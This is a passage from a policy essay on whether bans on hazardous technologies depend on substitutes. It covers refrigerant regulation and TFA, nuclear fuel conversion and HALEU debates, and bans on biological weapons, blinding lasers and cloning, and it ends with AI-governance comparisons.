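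Many American manufacturers opposed the delay. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket systems that run on carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to meet the original dates. John Hurst, who heads the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, told Chemnick that the change was "rewarding the companies that did not invest". The Alliance had fought limits on CFCs in 1980 under an earlier name, but its members now had a financial interest in keeping the original dates.

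Trade groups for equipment distributors and contractors challenged the rule in court (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Massachusetts, California and more than a dozen other states filed their own petition in July (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). But industry wasn't united. Alta Refrigeration sued because it thought EPA hadn't loosened the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*). The phase-down itself looks secure for now. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how EPA carries out the AIM Act (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

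The European Union has gone further than Kigali requires. A 2024 regulation turns the EU's phase-down of HFCs into a phase-out by 2050 and halves the quota in 2027. Since January 2026, it has barred manufacturers from selling new household refrigerators that contain any fluorinated greenhouse gas, including HFOs, unless safety rules require one.

### Trifluoroacetic acid

HFO-1234yf has a very low GWP because it breaks down within days, but almost every molecule becomes trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which lasts far longer and is carried by rain into soil and water. The two molecules weigh about the same, so a kilogram of leaked HFO-1234yf produces about a kilogram of TFA. HFC-134a produces much less because only 7–20% of its molecules become TFA.

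No known natural process removes TFA quickly from water, and ordinary water treatment doesn't remove it either. Finnian Freeling and colleagues measured an average of about 0.34 micrograms per liter in German rain in 2018–19, several times the level of the 1990s. Refrigerants are only one source. Some medicines also break down into TFA, and the EU's food safety agency notes that some pesticides do too (EFSA 2026).

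Experts disagree about how much harm trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) does. The scientists who advise the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly concluded that TFA from refrigerants poses little risk at present or expected levels. In the early 2020s, Germany's health guideline for TFA in drinking water was 60 micrograms per liter, while the Dutch guideline was 2.2.

European regulators have recently moved toward the more cautious view. In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction because of its effects on fetal development, and as very persistent and very mobile, according to Italy's environmental research institute, ISPRA (2026). The European Commission will decide what to do next (Terra Daily, *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction*). In July EFSA cut the daily intake of TFA it considers safe by a factor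 of about 3.5, to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. New limits for drinking water should follow (The Straits Times, *EU watchdog reduces safe level of exposure to ‘forever chemical’ TFA*, 2026).

At the new level, a person weighing 60 kilograms could safely consume 0.84 milligrams a day. Two liters of the German rainwater would contain less than a thousandth of that. People also take in TFA from food, and some groundwater contains much more than rain does, but these figures don't suggest that HFOs are poisoning anyone now. The better argument for limiting HFOs is that TFA accumulates. If scientists later find that it is more harmful than they thought, nobody will be able to remove it from the environment.

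A broader European proposal could restrict HFOs directly. In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed a ban on PFAS, the group of persistent chemicals that includes TFA and, by the proposal's definition, many refrigerants. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee kept refrigerants within the proposal even though it accepted that they generally have low toxicity and that some HFOs cause less warming, according to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*. EIA's *European Chemical Agency supports EU-wide restriction on ‘forever chemicals’* reports the committee's estimate that about 40,000 tonnes of fluorinated gases are emitted a year, plus almost 20,000 from transport. The true figures may be lower, because equipment leaks less than it used to.

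The risk committee favors a ban without exemptions, and EcoMundo's *PFAS restriction under REACH* notes that the committee specifically opposes exempting car air conditioning. *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026) reports that the agency's economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for particular uses and is due to give its final opinion by the end of 2026. The EU may therefore restrict HFO-1234yf, the chemical that carmakers adopted to comply with its own 2006 directive. That directive limited only GWP, and HFO-1234yf has a very low GWP.

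### Going back to older refrigerants

Engineers used ammonia, carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons as refrigerants before CFCs existed. These "natural" refrigerants don't damage the ozone layer, barely warm the climate and don't form TFA.

| Refrigerant | GWP | Main drawback | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propane | Less than 1 | Highly flammable | Small sealed units, such as shop display cabinets and some heat pumps |
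| Carbon dioxide | 1 | High pressure; less efficient in hot weather | Supermarkets and some cars |
| Ammonia | 0 | Toxic | Warehouses and factories with trained staff |

Refrigerants such as propane still have the drawbacks that made CFCs attractive, but engineers can now manage them better. A small sealed unit needs so little propane that a leak is unlikely to cause a dangerous fire. In 2019 an international standards body raised the limit for flammable refrigerants in refrigerated shop cabinets from 150 grams to about 500. The old limit had kept propane out of larger cabinets, so an apparently technical obstacle was partly due to the standard.

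Efficiency matters too, because running an air conditioner often causes more warming than its leaks do. If a unit eventually leaks a kilogram of refrigerant with a GWP of 2,000, the leak causes as much warming as 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the unit uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for 15 years, and each kilowatt-hour emits half a kilogram of carbon dioxide, its electricity adds 7.5 tonnes. A natural refrigerant that made the unit use 27% more electricity would cancel the benefit of avoiding the leak. Propane is usually about as efficient as the HFCs it replaces, but carbon dioxide may be less efficient in a hot country.

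### Failure or correction?

Critics can point out that the chemical industry has replaced CFCs with HFCs and HFCs with HFOs, and that regulators have found a new problem each time. On this view, producers keep choosing fluorinated molecules because they can patent them, while anyone can sell propane. The history of household refrigerators supports this criticism well, because American manufacturers kept using HFC-134a for decades after Germany switched to hydrocarbons.

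But the known harm from each replacement was much smaller than from the one before. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), a review that counts six changes of refrigerant technology in a century, calls the history "an ongoing science and policy success story". It estimates that without controls, CFCs and related chemicals could have caused as much warming as 24–76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. HFC emissions in 2020 were equivalent to 1.45 billion tonnes. Waiting for something better than HFC-134a in car air conditioning would have meant more years of CFC-12, because nobody had a proven natural alternative in 1990.

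The history of car refrigerants therefore looks mostly like correction, while that of household refrigerators looks more like an avoidable detour. The correction was slow in both cases. Most developing countries don't have to cut HFCs below their baselines until 2029, which is 39 years after the IPCC published the warming potential of HFC-134a.

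## Nuclear fuel: safer designs and states that want the dangerous one

Some governments have wanted nuclear technology partly because it can produce material for bombs, whereas nobody bought CFCs because they damaged the ozone layer. A safer fuel can supply the same electricity or research as a hazardous one, but its safety has no value to a government that wants a bomb.

Since the 1970s the United States has promoted safer nuclear fuels. It couldn't persuade its main allies to stop separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, but it has helped dozens of research reactors give up weapons-usable uranium.

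### Enrichment and plutonium

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, today usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Under international rules, uranium enriched to less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched (LEU), and uranium enriched to 20% or more is highly enriched (HEU).

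A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. The last column shows how much uranium remains as a plant removes the uranium-238, assuming it loses no uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 | Name | Typical use | Uranium remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | A few types of power and research reactor | 1,000 kg |
| 4% | LEU | Most power reactors | 175 kg |
| Just under 20% | High-assay LEU (HALEU) | Converted research reactors, many new reactor designs | 35 kg |
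| 90% | HEU | Weapons, some research and submarine reactors | 8 kg |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Reaching 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths.

Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then go into new fuel or a bomb. The safer alternative, called a once-through cycle, is to use the uranium once and store the spent fuel.

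### Why the United States gave up reprocessing

In the early 1970s the nuclear industry expected to need reprocessing. Many engineers thought uranium would run short and planned breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Then in 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

President Gerald Ford put American commercial reprocessing on hold on October 28, 1976, five days before an election, according to a history published by PBS. Officials had also given him the option of continuing as before. Their paper, printed in the State Department's historical series, described that option as accepting that reprocessing would inevitably spread. In *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) said that avoiding the spread of weapons must come before economic interests. But he also admitted that no single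 nation could control reprocessing technology, because the United States by then supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports.

President Jimmy Carter went further in April 1977 and deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. A private reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, would get no federal help. Carter (1977) argued in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* that the country could run an economic nuclear power program without reprocessing. American utilities already had a substitute when he made this decision, since they could buy uranium, use it once and store the spent fuel.

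It also proved cheaper. President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but nobody opened a commercial reprocessing plant. Uranium turned out to be more abundant than planners had expected. Two decades of experience showed at least that American utilities didn't need plutonium. Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, went further and wrote that those decades had "dramatically demonstrated the wisdom" of Carter's policy.

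### The search for a fuel cycle that couldn't make bombs

Carter also proposed an international study, partly to develop fuel cycles that gave no direct access to weapons material. The study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* counts 66 participating countries and 134 working-group meetings. The participants agreed at the start that the results would not bind them.

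Engineers proposed leaving plutonium mixed with uranium, "spiking" it with intensely radioactive material, or building reprocessing and fuel plants side by side so that nobody had to transport plutonium. One scheme, CIVEX, would have kept the plutonium in breeder fuel too radioactive to handle safely. The Heritage Foundation's *CIVEX Fuel Cycle* (1978) called it "the solution to nuclear proliferation" in its subtitle.

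INFCE's experts were less hopeful. They concluded that technical measures greatly reduce the risk of theft but do little to stop a country from acquiring weapons, according to *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memo to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They considered inspections and other safeguards more important. The memo is credible on this point because the finding was awkward for the US government, which had proposed the study.

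Thieves who steal spiked plutonium need a heavily shielded chemical plant to purify it, which they are unlikely to have, but a government that owns a reprocessing plant already has one. Making the material harder to use could give other countries time to respond, according to an engineering study, *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle*, but the delay is useful only if they do respond.

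Farinelli found that INFCE had produced no really new strategy that would be especially good at resisting proliferation, at least in the time available. Even so, in 1999 the Department of Energy set up another task force to look for ways to make civilian nuclear power more resistant to proliferation.

### Why other countries kept reprocessing

Carter did not try to make countries close their reprocessing plants. *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, a newspaper report of the announcement, says he did not want to stop France and Germany but would urge them not to sell such plants abroad.

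INFCE found that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money, so these countries had little economic reason to continue, at least in the near term. But some governments valued reprocessing because it made them less dependent on imported fuel, and they expected much larger benefits if breeder reactors became cheap. The United States had large coal reserves, as Carter acknowledged, while many other countries had few alternatives to imported oil.

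Ford and Carter both offered guaranteed supplies of uranium fuel instead. A country with reliable deliveries has less need for its own plutonium, so this was a good substitute in principle. But it depended on countries trusting the supplier to deliver. Ford admitted in his own statement that American enrichment plants had been fully booked since mid-1974 and could accept no new orders. The European Commission complained in *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) that INFCE had not removed fears that governments acting alone would disrupt the nuclear trade.

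The Commission concluded that INFCE had largely justified Europe's policy of keeping plutonium recycling open. The Commission had industries to protect, but INFCE did find that no fuel cycle was free of risk and that none was inherently incompatible with preventing the spread of weapons. In Britain, a member of Parliament asked whether the study had vindicated the country's position on reprocessing (Hansard, 1980). Hanrahan's memo was partly meant to rebut claims that the United States now agreed with the study's more favorable remarks about reprocessing.

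France, Britain and Japan continued with their plans. Britain stopped reprocessing only in 2022, after breeder reactors had failed for decades to become commercial. These governments mostly wanted reprocessing for energy security rather than for weapons, which France and Britain already had. The once-through cycle gave them electricity but not the independence they hoped to get from plutonium.

### Converting research reactors

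Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. The United States and the Soviet Union exported many that ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU), which packs a lot of uranium-235 into a small core and so produces an intense flow of neutrons. Many of these reactors were at universities and institutes with much weaker security than a weapons site.

In 1978 the United States began a program to convert these reactors to LEU. The difficulty was fitting enough uranium-235 into the same space. Fuel enriched to 19.75% needs about 4.7 times as much uranium as 93% fuel for the same amount of uranium-235. The HEU fuels of the time typically contained no more than about 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter, so engineers had to make much denser LEU fuels.

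Their main success was uranium silicide, which holds up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter. American regulators approved it in 1988. Some powerful reactors need still more uranium in the same space, so engineers have been developing uranium-molybdenum alloys for them. The densest version, a solid metal foil, holds more than 15 grams. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the program, explains in *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* that many of the remaining reactors can't meet their performance requirements with any LEU fuel that regulators have approved.

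The Soviet Union made a similar effort. By the time it collapsed, it had moved most of the reactors it supplied abroad to 36% enriched fuel, which is still HEU, and then the money ran out. Von Hippel (2004) reports that the American program had converted 31 reactors by the end of 2003, 11 of them in the United States.

Progress then sped up. By the mid-2010s, 68 reactors and one isotope plant had been converted and another 26 reactors had closed, according to Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money*. Silicide fuel had been available since 1988, so new chemistry can't explain most of the acceleration. After September 11, 2001, the US government took nuclear terrorism more seriously, and in 2004 it launched a larger program.

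NNSA later counted 104 research reactors and five isotope facilities that had converted or closed. When Kyoto University converted a test reactor, NNSA called it the 111th facility. These totals overstate how many users accepted the substitute, because they include closures. Closures made up more than a quarter of the total in the Physics Today figures. Some old reactors would have closed anyway, although closing a reactor also ends the hazard once its fuel is removed.

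That last step can take decades. Venezuela's research reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but the last of its HEU, contained in about 13.5 kilograms of uranium, did not leave until 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) counted 33 countries, plus Taiwan, that had given up all their HEU. Africa's last HEU-fueled research reactor, in Nigeria, switched away from HEU in late 2018, according to Nunez's *The ongoing effort to convert the world’s research reactors* (2020).

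The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) counted 72 civilian research reactors still using HEU and showed the program continuing until 2035.

### A law that made customers promise to switch

Congress gave the program a legal lever in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The law allowed exports of HEU for a reactor only under three conditions:

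- No LEU fuel or target could yet be used in that reactor.
- The customer had promised to switch once a suitable one existed.
- The United States was actively developing one for that reactor.

This substitution test avoided two problems that arose in other cases. To keep getting HEU, a customer had to promise to switch later as well as show that no substitute existed, and the government could not wait for someone else to invent the substitute.

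U.S. pressure worked only on customers who needed American uranium. In 2004, despite U.S. objections, Germany opened a research reactor near Munich that ran on highly enriched uranium supplied by Russia.

### Medical isotopes and the certification of 2021

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a short-lived radioactive isotope, in millions of scans a year. It comes from molybdenum-99, which producers usually make by putting uranium "targets" into a research reactor. Molybdenum-99 loses half its radioactivity in under three days, so nobody can stockpile it, and a ban that interrupted production could quickly leave patients without scans.

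In 2005 Congress loosened the 1992 conditions on HEU exports for isotope producers in Canada and four European countries. But the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which became law on January 2, 2013, banned HEU exports for isotope production after seven years, subject to a check on supply.

The Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) for Medical Isotope Production* (2021) describes the check. The energy and health secretaries could jointly certify that the world was producing enough molybdenum-99 without HEU to meet American patients' needs, and that HEU exports were no longer necessary for this purpose. Otherwise, the energy secretary could certify that supply was insufficient and that exporting HEU was the best temporary remedy, which would delay the ban for no more than six years in total.

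| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2, 2013 | The act becomes law |
| January 2, 2020 | The ban is due, but the energy secretary certifies a shortage, delaying it by up to two years |
| April 2020 | Regulators issue what proves to be the last export license before the ban |
| December 20, 2021 | The department announces the joint certification of adequate supply |
| January 2, 2022 | The certification takes effect and triggers the ban |

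The Department of Energy (2020) had promised to review the market regularly during the delay. The Department of Energy (2021) presented the certification as support for American companies and a step against proliferation. By then three of the four major producers used only LEU. The fourth still used some HEU and finished converting in 2023.

The act's deadline gave producers a reason to convert before an adequate supply existed, which fits the ban-first account. But the government also helped producers convert, and from 2013 Medicare paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without HEU.

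The isotope law's time limit also mattered, because no finding about supply could have postponed the ban beyond January 2026. The mercury treaty has no such limit, so China can postpone the ban on mercury in vinyl chloride production for as long as it disputes the substitutes. The officials who made the supply finding also worked for a government that wanted HEU exports to end, not for the companies that used HEU.

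The ban is narrow. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021) notes that other American HEU exports are still possible, including fuel for research reactors that can't yet convert.

### Users who want neutrons and states that want weapons

The operators of most research reactors wanted neutrons, and low-enriched uranium (LEU) provided them almost as well. Converting took time and sacrificed some performance, but the United States helped pay for it, and operators who refused risked losing their fuel supply. The isotope companies were in a similar position, since a hospital can't tell from an isotope how enriched the uranium used to make it was.

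LEU takes away something valuable to a state that wants the option of building weapons, and even free reactor fuel does not compensate for that loss. Similarly, in the treaty model, a free substitute still left a reason to defect when keeping the hazard gave an advantage over rivals. According to the European Commission, INFCE recognized that the decision to acquire nuclear weapons is essentially political and comes from a country's view of its own security. INFCE added that civilian nuclear power is neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make such weapons.

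India's 1974 device shows that a safer fuel may matter little to a state that wants a bomb. The Canadian-supplied reactor ran on natural uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb, but India separated plutonium from the spent fuel.

States that want weapons also look for substitutes. In 1978, under American pressure, France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. Pakistan was already working on centrifuges, and it made its first bombs from its own enriched uranium.

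Pressure sometimes succeeded. Ford's statement said that the United States had firmly opposed reprocessing in South Korea and Taiwan, and it welcomed their decisions to forgo it. Both gave up reprocessing because they risked losing American military protection, which was worth more to them than a reprocessing plant, and not because they had a better fuel.

Conversion still makes it harder for some states to build weapons. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash program to extract HEU from the fuel of its French and Soviet research reactors, but the Gulf War interrupted it. If those reactors had run on LEU, their fuel would have contained no HEU to extract. But most countries that converted were not trying to build weapons, so we can't credit conversion with keeping them non-nuclear. The clearest benefit of conversion is that terrorists have fewer places to steal HEU from.

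### When a safer plant can make the dangerous fuel

A country that wants only LEU may reasonably want its own enrichment plant, but the same plant can produce HEU. According to Hanrahan's summary, INFCE considered producing HEU in such a plant extremely difficult. That was more plausible in 1980, when most enrichment capacity used gaseous diffusion, a slow process that pushes uranium gas through thousands of barriers. Centrifuges hold very little uranium, and operators can feed enriched uranium back in or reconnect the machines to enrich it further.

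Iran cited its need for the safer fuel to justify enriching uranium closer to weapons grade. The United States supplied Tehran's research reactor with highly enriched uranium in the 1960s, and Argentina later converted the reactor to fuel enriched to just under 20%. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself. The reactor did need fuel, but enriching uranium to that level is also about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade. Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium at that level.

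The reactor conversion had worked as intended, since Tehran no longer needed HEU. But it did not remove Iran's ability to make HEU, and needing the safer fuel gave Iran a respectable reason to enrich uranium.

### Is fuel just under 20% safe enough?

Conversion has depended on the assumption that uranium enriched to less than 20% is not usable in weapons. In a *Science* article, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argue that the real limit is lower. After American weapons scientists studied the question in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium below 10% was unusable in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% was usable if someone had enough of it. Later rules exempted everything below 20%, for reasons that remain classified.

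Kemp and colleagues estimate that several hundred to about 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75% could produce an explosion at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They used a formula from the wartime bomb project that estimates an explosion's size from the dimensions of the uranium core and how fast the chain reaction grows. A 1,000-kilogram ball would be only 46 centimeters across, though the rest of the weapon would add size and weight.

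The exemption mattered little while only research reactors used small quantities of this fuel. Many new power reactors would need hundreds or thousands of kilograms each, so the same enrichment level can be a safer substitute in a university reactor but a new hazard in a power plant. Kemp and colleagues propose capping enrichment for power reactors at between 10% and 12%, or guarding larger quantities of HALEU as strictly as HEU.

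Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find Kemp and colleagues' argument unconvincing. They want governments to weigh the risk against the benefits of higher enrichment, and say a lower limit would harm nuclear technology. Kemp and colleagues had said many designs could go ahead under a lower limit with modest economic consequences. The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 people in the field, also objected to the Kemp article in an open letter.

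Outsiders can't settle the dispute over bomb design because the most relevant tests are secret. But even if HALEU can't explode without further enrichment, a state with a stock of it and some centrifuges would need to do only the last tenth of the enrichment work to make weapons-grade uranium.

In January 2025 NNSA's head said the agency was finalizing plans to ask the National Academies to study HALEU's proliferation risks (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, 2025). The government has continued to distribute the fuel, and in July 2026 it made a third round of allocations, for a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the Air Force (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026). If the government later adopts a lower limit, it may have to impose that limit on companies that have already designed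 their reactors around HALEU.

### Plutonium as fuel again

The United States is also reconsidering plutonium as a fuel. It had been diluting surplus plutonium from its weapons program and burying it in New Mexico. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop most of this and find ways to use the material as fuel. The department is negotiating with five companies over nearly 20 tonnes (Department of Energy, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms to make a first bomb, so this would be enough for roughly 2,500 bombs.

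The department promises binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight. Experts quoted by Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, consider the plan risky. The United States already has the bomb, so the danger is mainly theft and the example the plan sets. American diplomats would find it harder to tell other countries that they don't need plutonium fuel while American companies were using it.

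The department also wants to rebuild more of the nuclear fuel industry in the United States. In July 2026 it named five states as possible hosts for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses" (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). By December it had chosen Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma for talks on host agreements, according to Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the campuses could include places to store or dispose of spent fuel.

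Cost may limit the plutonium program more than policy does. The companies must pay to design, build, run and dismantle their own recycling plants. When Reagan allowed commercial reprocessing in 1981, fresh uranium was cheap enough that no company pursued it.

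## Comparing the cases, with bans that had no substitute

Governments that restricted a hazardous technology, from CFCs to reactor fuel, nearly always knew of at least one possible replacement. To find out whether a ban needs a substitute, we have to look at bans where the substitute was doubtful or missing, such as those on biological weapons, lasers designed to blind people, and human reproductive cloning.

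### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. In 1972 governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

The United States arguably already had a substitute for biological weapons, because nuclear weapons were more reliable both for deterring an enemy and for killing large numbers of people. A 1969 government review concluded that biological weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage.

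Nixon treated chemical weapons differently, promising not to use lethal ones first but keeping them for retaliation. Some advisers thought chemical weapons filled a gap between conventional and nuclear war in Europe, whereas biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary of the official documents, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had wanted officials to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it lumped two separate programs together. Officials gave up only the weapons that seemed redundant, which suggests that the alternatives did affect the decision.

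However, *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. By this account, Nixon was partly trying to mislead poorer countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth the effort, because American planners feared that such countries would use them as a "poor man's atomic bomb." Biological weapons were themselves the substitute for a country without nuclear weapons, and nuclear arms could replace them only for the few governments that had both. Most of the other countries that joined the convention had no biological weapons either, so they gave up only the option of having them.

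The Soviet Union had nuclear and conventional forces comparable to America's. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements and blames the convention's reliance on countries to report on themselves. The convention has no formal inspections, and the United States rejected one proposal for verifying compliance because it might expose companies' proprietary information. In December 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres complained that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

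Both superpowers had the same substitute, so the substitute can't explain why only one of them stopped. The lack of inspections can't fully explain it either, since the United States stopped without being inspected. But inspections would have made the Soviet program harder to hide. The 1993 treaty on chemical weapons provides for inspections, yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining it.

### Blinding lasers

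By the 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a few countries were developing portable lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one, and the US Army was developing another. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, and that October governments added a protocol on blinding lasers to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. The US Army canceled its weapon the same month.

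The protocol is narrow. It prohibits countries from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not from making them. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and they don't break the rule if a range-finding laser blinds someone by accident.

Governments banned blinding lasers because they considered them especially cruel, and could do so easily because no army yet relied on them. Armies had many other ways to disable an enemy, but most of these substitutes were not safer, because a soldier who isn't blinded may be shot instead.

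### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within a year, European governments had opened for signature a treaty that banned cloning human beings. Many countries passed their own bans, including Britain in 2001.

Cloning is the clearest counterexample to the claim that governments ban things only once a substitute exists. It had no substitute as a way to give a genetically related child to someone who has no eggs or sperm, or to produce a copy of a particular person. People who can't conceive have other ways of becoming parents, such as in vitro fertilization, donated eggs or sperm, and adoption, but none of them does either of those things.

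The bans also required little sacrifice, because cloning had no customers and no industry. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and no responsible doctor would have offered patients a procedure that failed so often.

Negotiations for a worldwide treaty failed anyway. Governments broadly agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but some also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, and others refused. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. In 2006 Japanese scientists turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 researchers did the same with human cells. These cells could substitute for cloned embryos in much of the research scientists had hoped to do, but governments still have not adopted a treaty.

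In all three cases, most governments lost little by giving up the technology. In the treaty model, a government cares about how much it would lose by stopping. A good substitute can reduce that loss, but the loss is also small if the technology doesn't work well yet or if few people want it. Blinding lasers and cloning suggest that a government can most easily do without a substitute when it acts before a technology has users, factories and investors. By the time scientists recognized the harm from CFCs, leaded gasoline and asbestos, many people already depended on them.

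### How others have compared cases of restraint

Some researchers have compiled a surprisingly long list of technologies that governments considered and then abandoned. Governments started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programs and dropped most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The United States also gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft.

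These lists show that competition doesn't force governments to build everything they can imagine, but the reasons governments stopped are much harder to establish. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and radiological weapons offered little to a country with atomic bombs, so abandoning them may not have taken much restraint. But people also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, which can lead them to overlook real restraint.

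Popular comparisons usually start with a few famous bans, such as those on chemical weapons, child labor and CFCs, and their conclusion is that moral concern matters less than who profits. Child labor in the United States fits this fairly well. During the Great Depression, many unemployed adults wanted the jobs held by children, so the substitute for child workers was a large group of people who could vote. But these comparisons often include the disputed account of CFCs, in which a producer develops a safer chemical and then wants the old one banned. Some also include the claim that Greenpeace demonstrated an alternative before the ban, but its refrigerator dates from 1992, five years after governments agreed to halve CFC use.

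Academic work on AI relies heavily on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works, found through database and web searches, that draw on the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. It finds that nuclear history can provide useful concepts and warnings about failed policies, and can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even though the two technologies differ greatly. These findings don't show how often bans succeed, and the 43 works can't be counted as independent cases because they all draw on the same technology.

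The nuclear studies also give explanations that have little to do with substitutes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could each destroy the other.

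Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, includes substitutes explicitly. The paper examines situations in which each party gains by continuing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. It then compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight features that might make agreement easier, one of which is whether a substitute exists. The current version, from November 2026, gives these ratings:

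- Chemical and biological weapons: yes, because conventional arms serve most of the same military purposes.
- Nuclear weapons: partial, because conventional forces don't fully replace nuclear deterrence.
- AI: none, so anyone who holds back risks falling behind.

An earlier version rated nuclear weapons "yes" and found AI worse placed than the weapons on all eight features, which the revised paper changes to "most." The revision also corrects its use of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. The earlier version cited him to support the view that voluntary restraint is inherently unstable, but Dasdan now acknowledges that Maas argued that arms races are not inevitable and that governments can manage or stop them.

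Dasdan's mathematical results have computer-checked proofs, but the ratings are one person's judgments, as the paper says. Even if every rating is right, three columns are too few to show which of the eight features matters. Chemical and biological weapons have a substitute, but they also carry a strong taboo and have limited military value, and any of these could explain the treaties. The rating also treats AI as a single technology, so it doesn't address whether one kind of AI could replace another.

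### The cases side by side

The table uses the six stages of readiness, from known in principle to accepted by users. Where no government adopted a ban, the table gives the date of the main decision.

| Case | Readiness of the substitute at the time | Who owned the substitute | Did a user gain by keeping the hazard? | Could others detect violations? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in American sprays, 1978 | Accepted by users | Nobody in particular | Hardly | Yes | Ban confirmed a switch already made |
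| CFCs in refrigeration, 1987 | Known in principle | A few large chemical companies | Yes, lower costs | Mostly | Phase-down, then phase-out |
| Lead in American car fuel, 1973 | Made at scale | Refiners | Yes, cheaper octane | Mostly, despite false credits | Phase-down, then ban |
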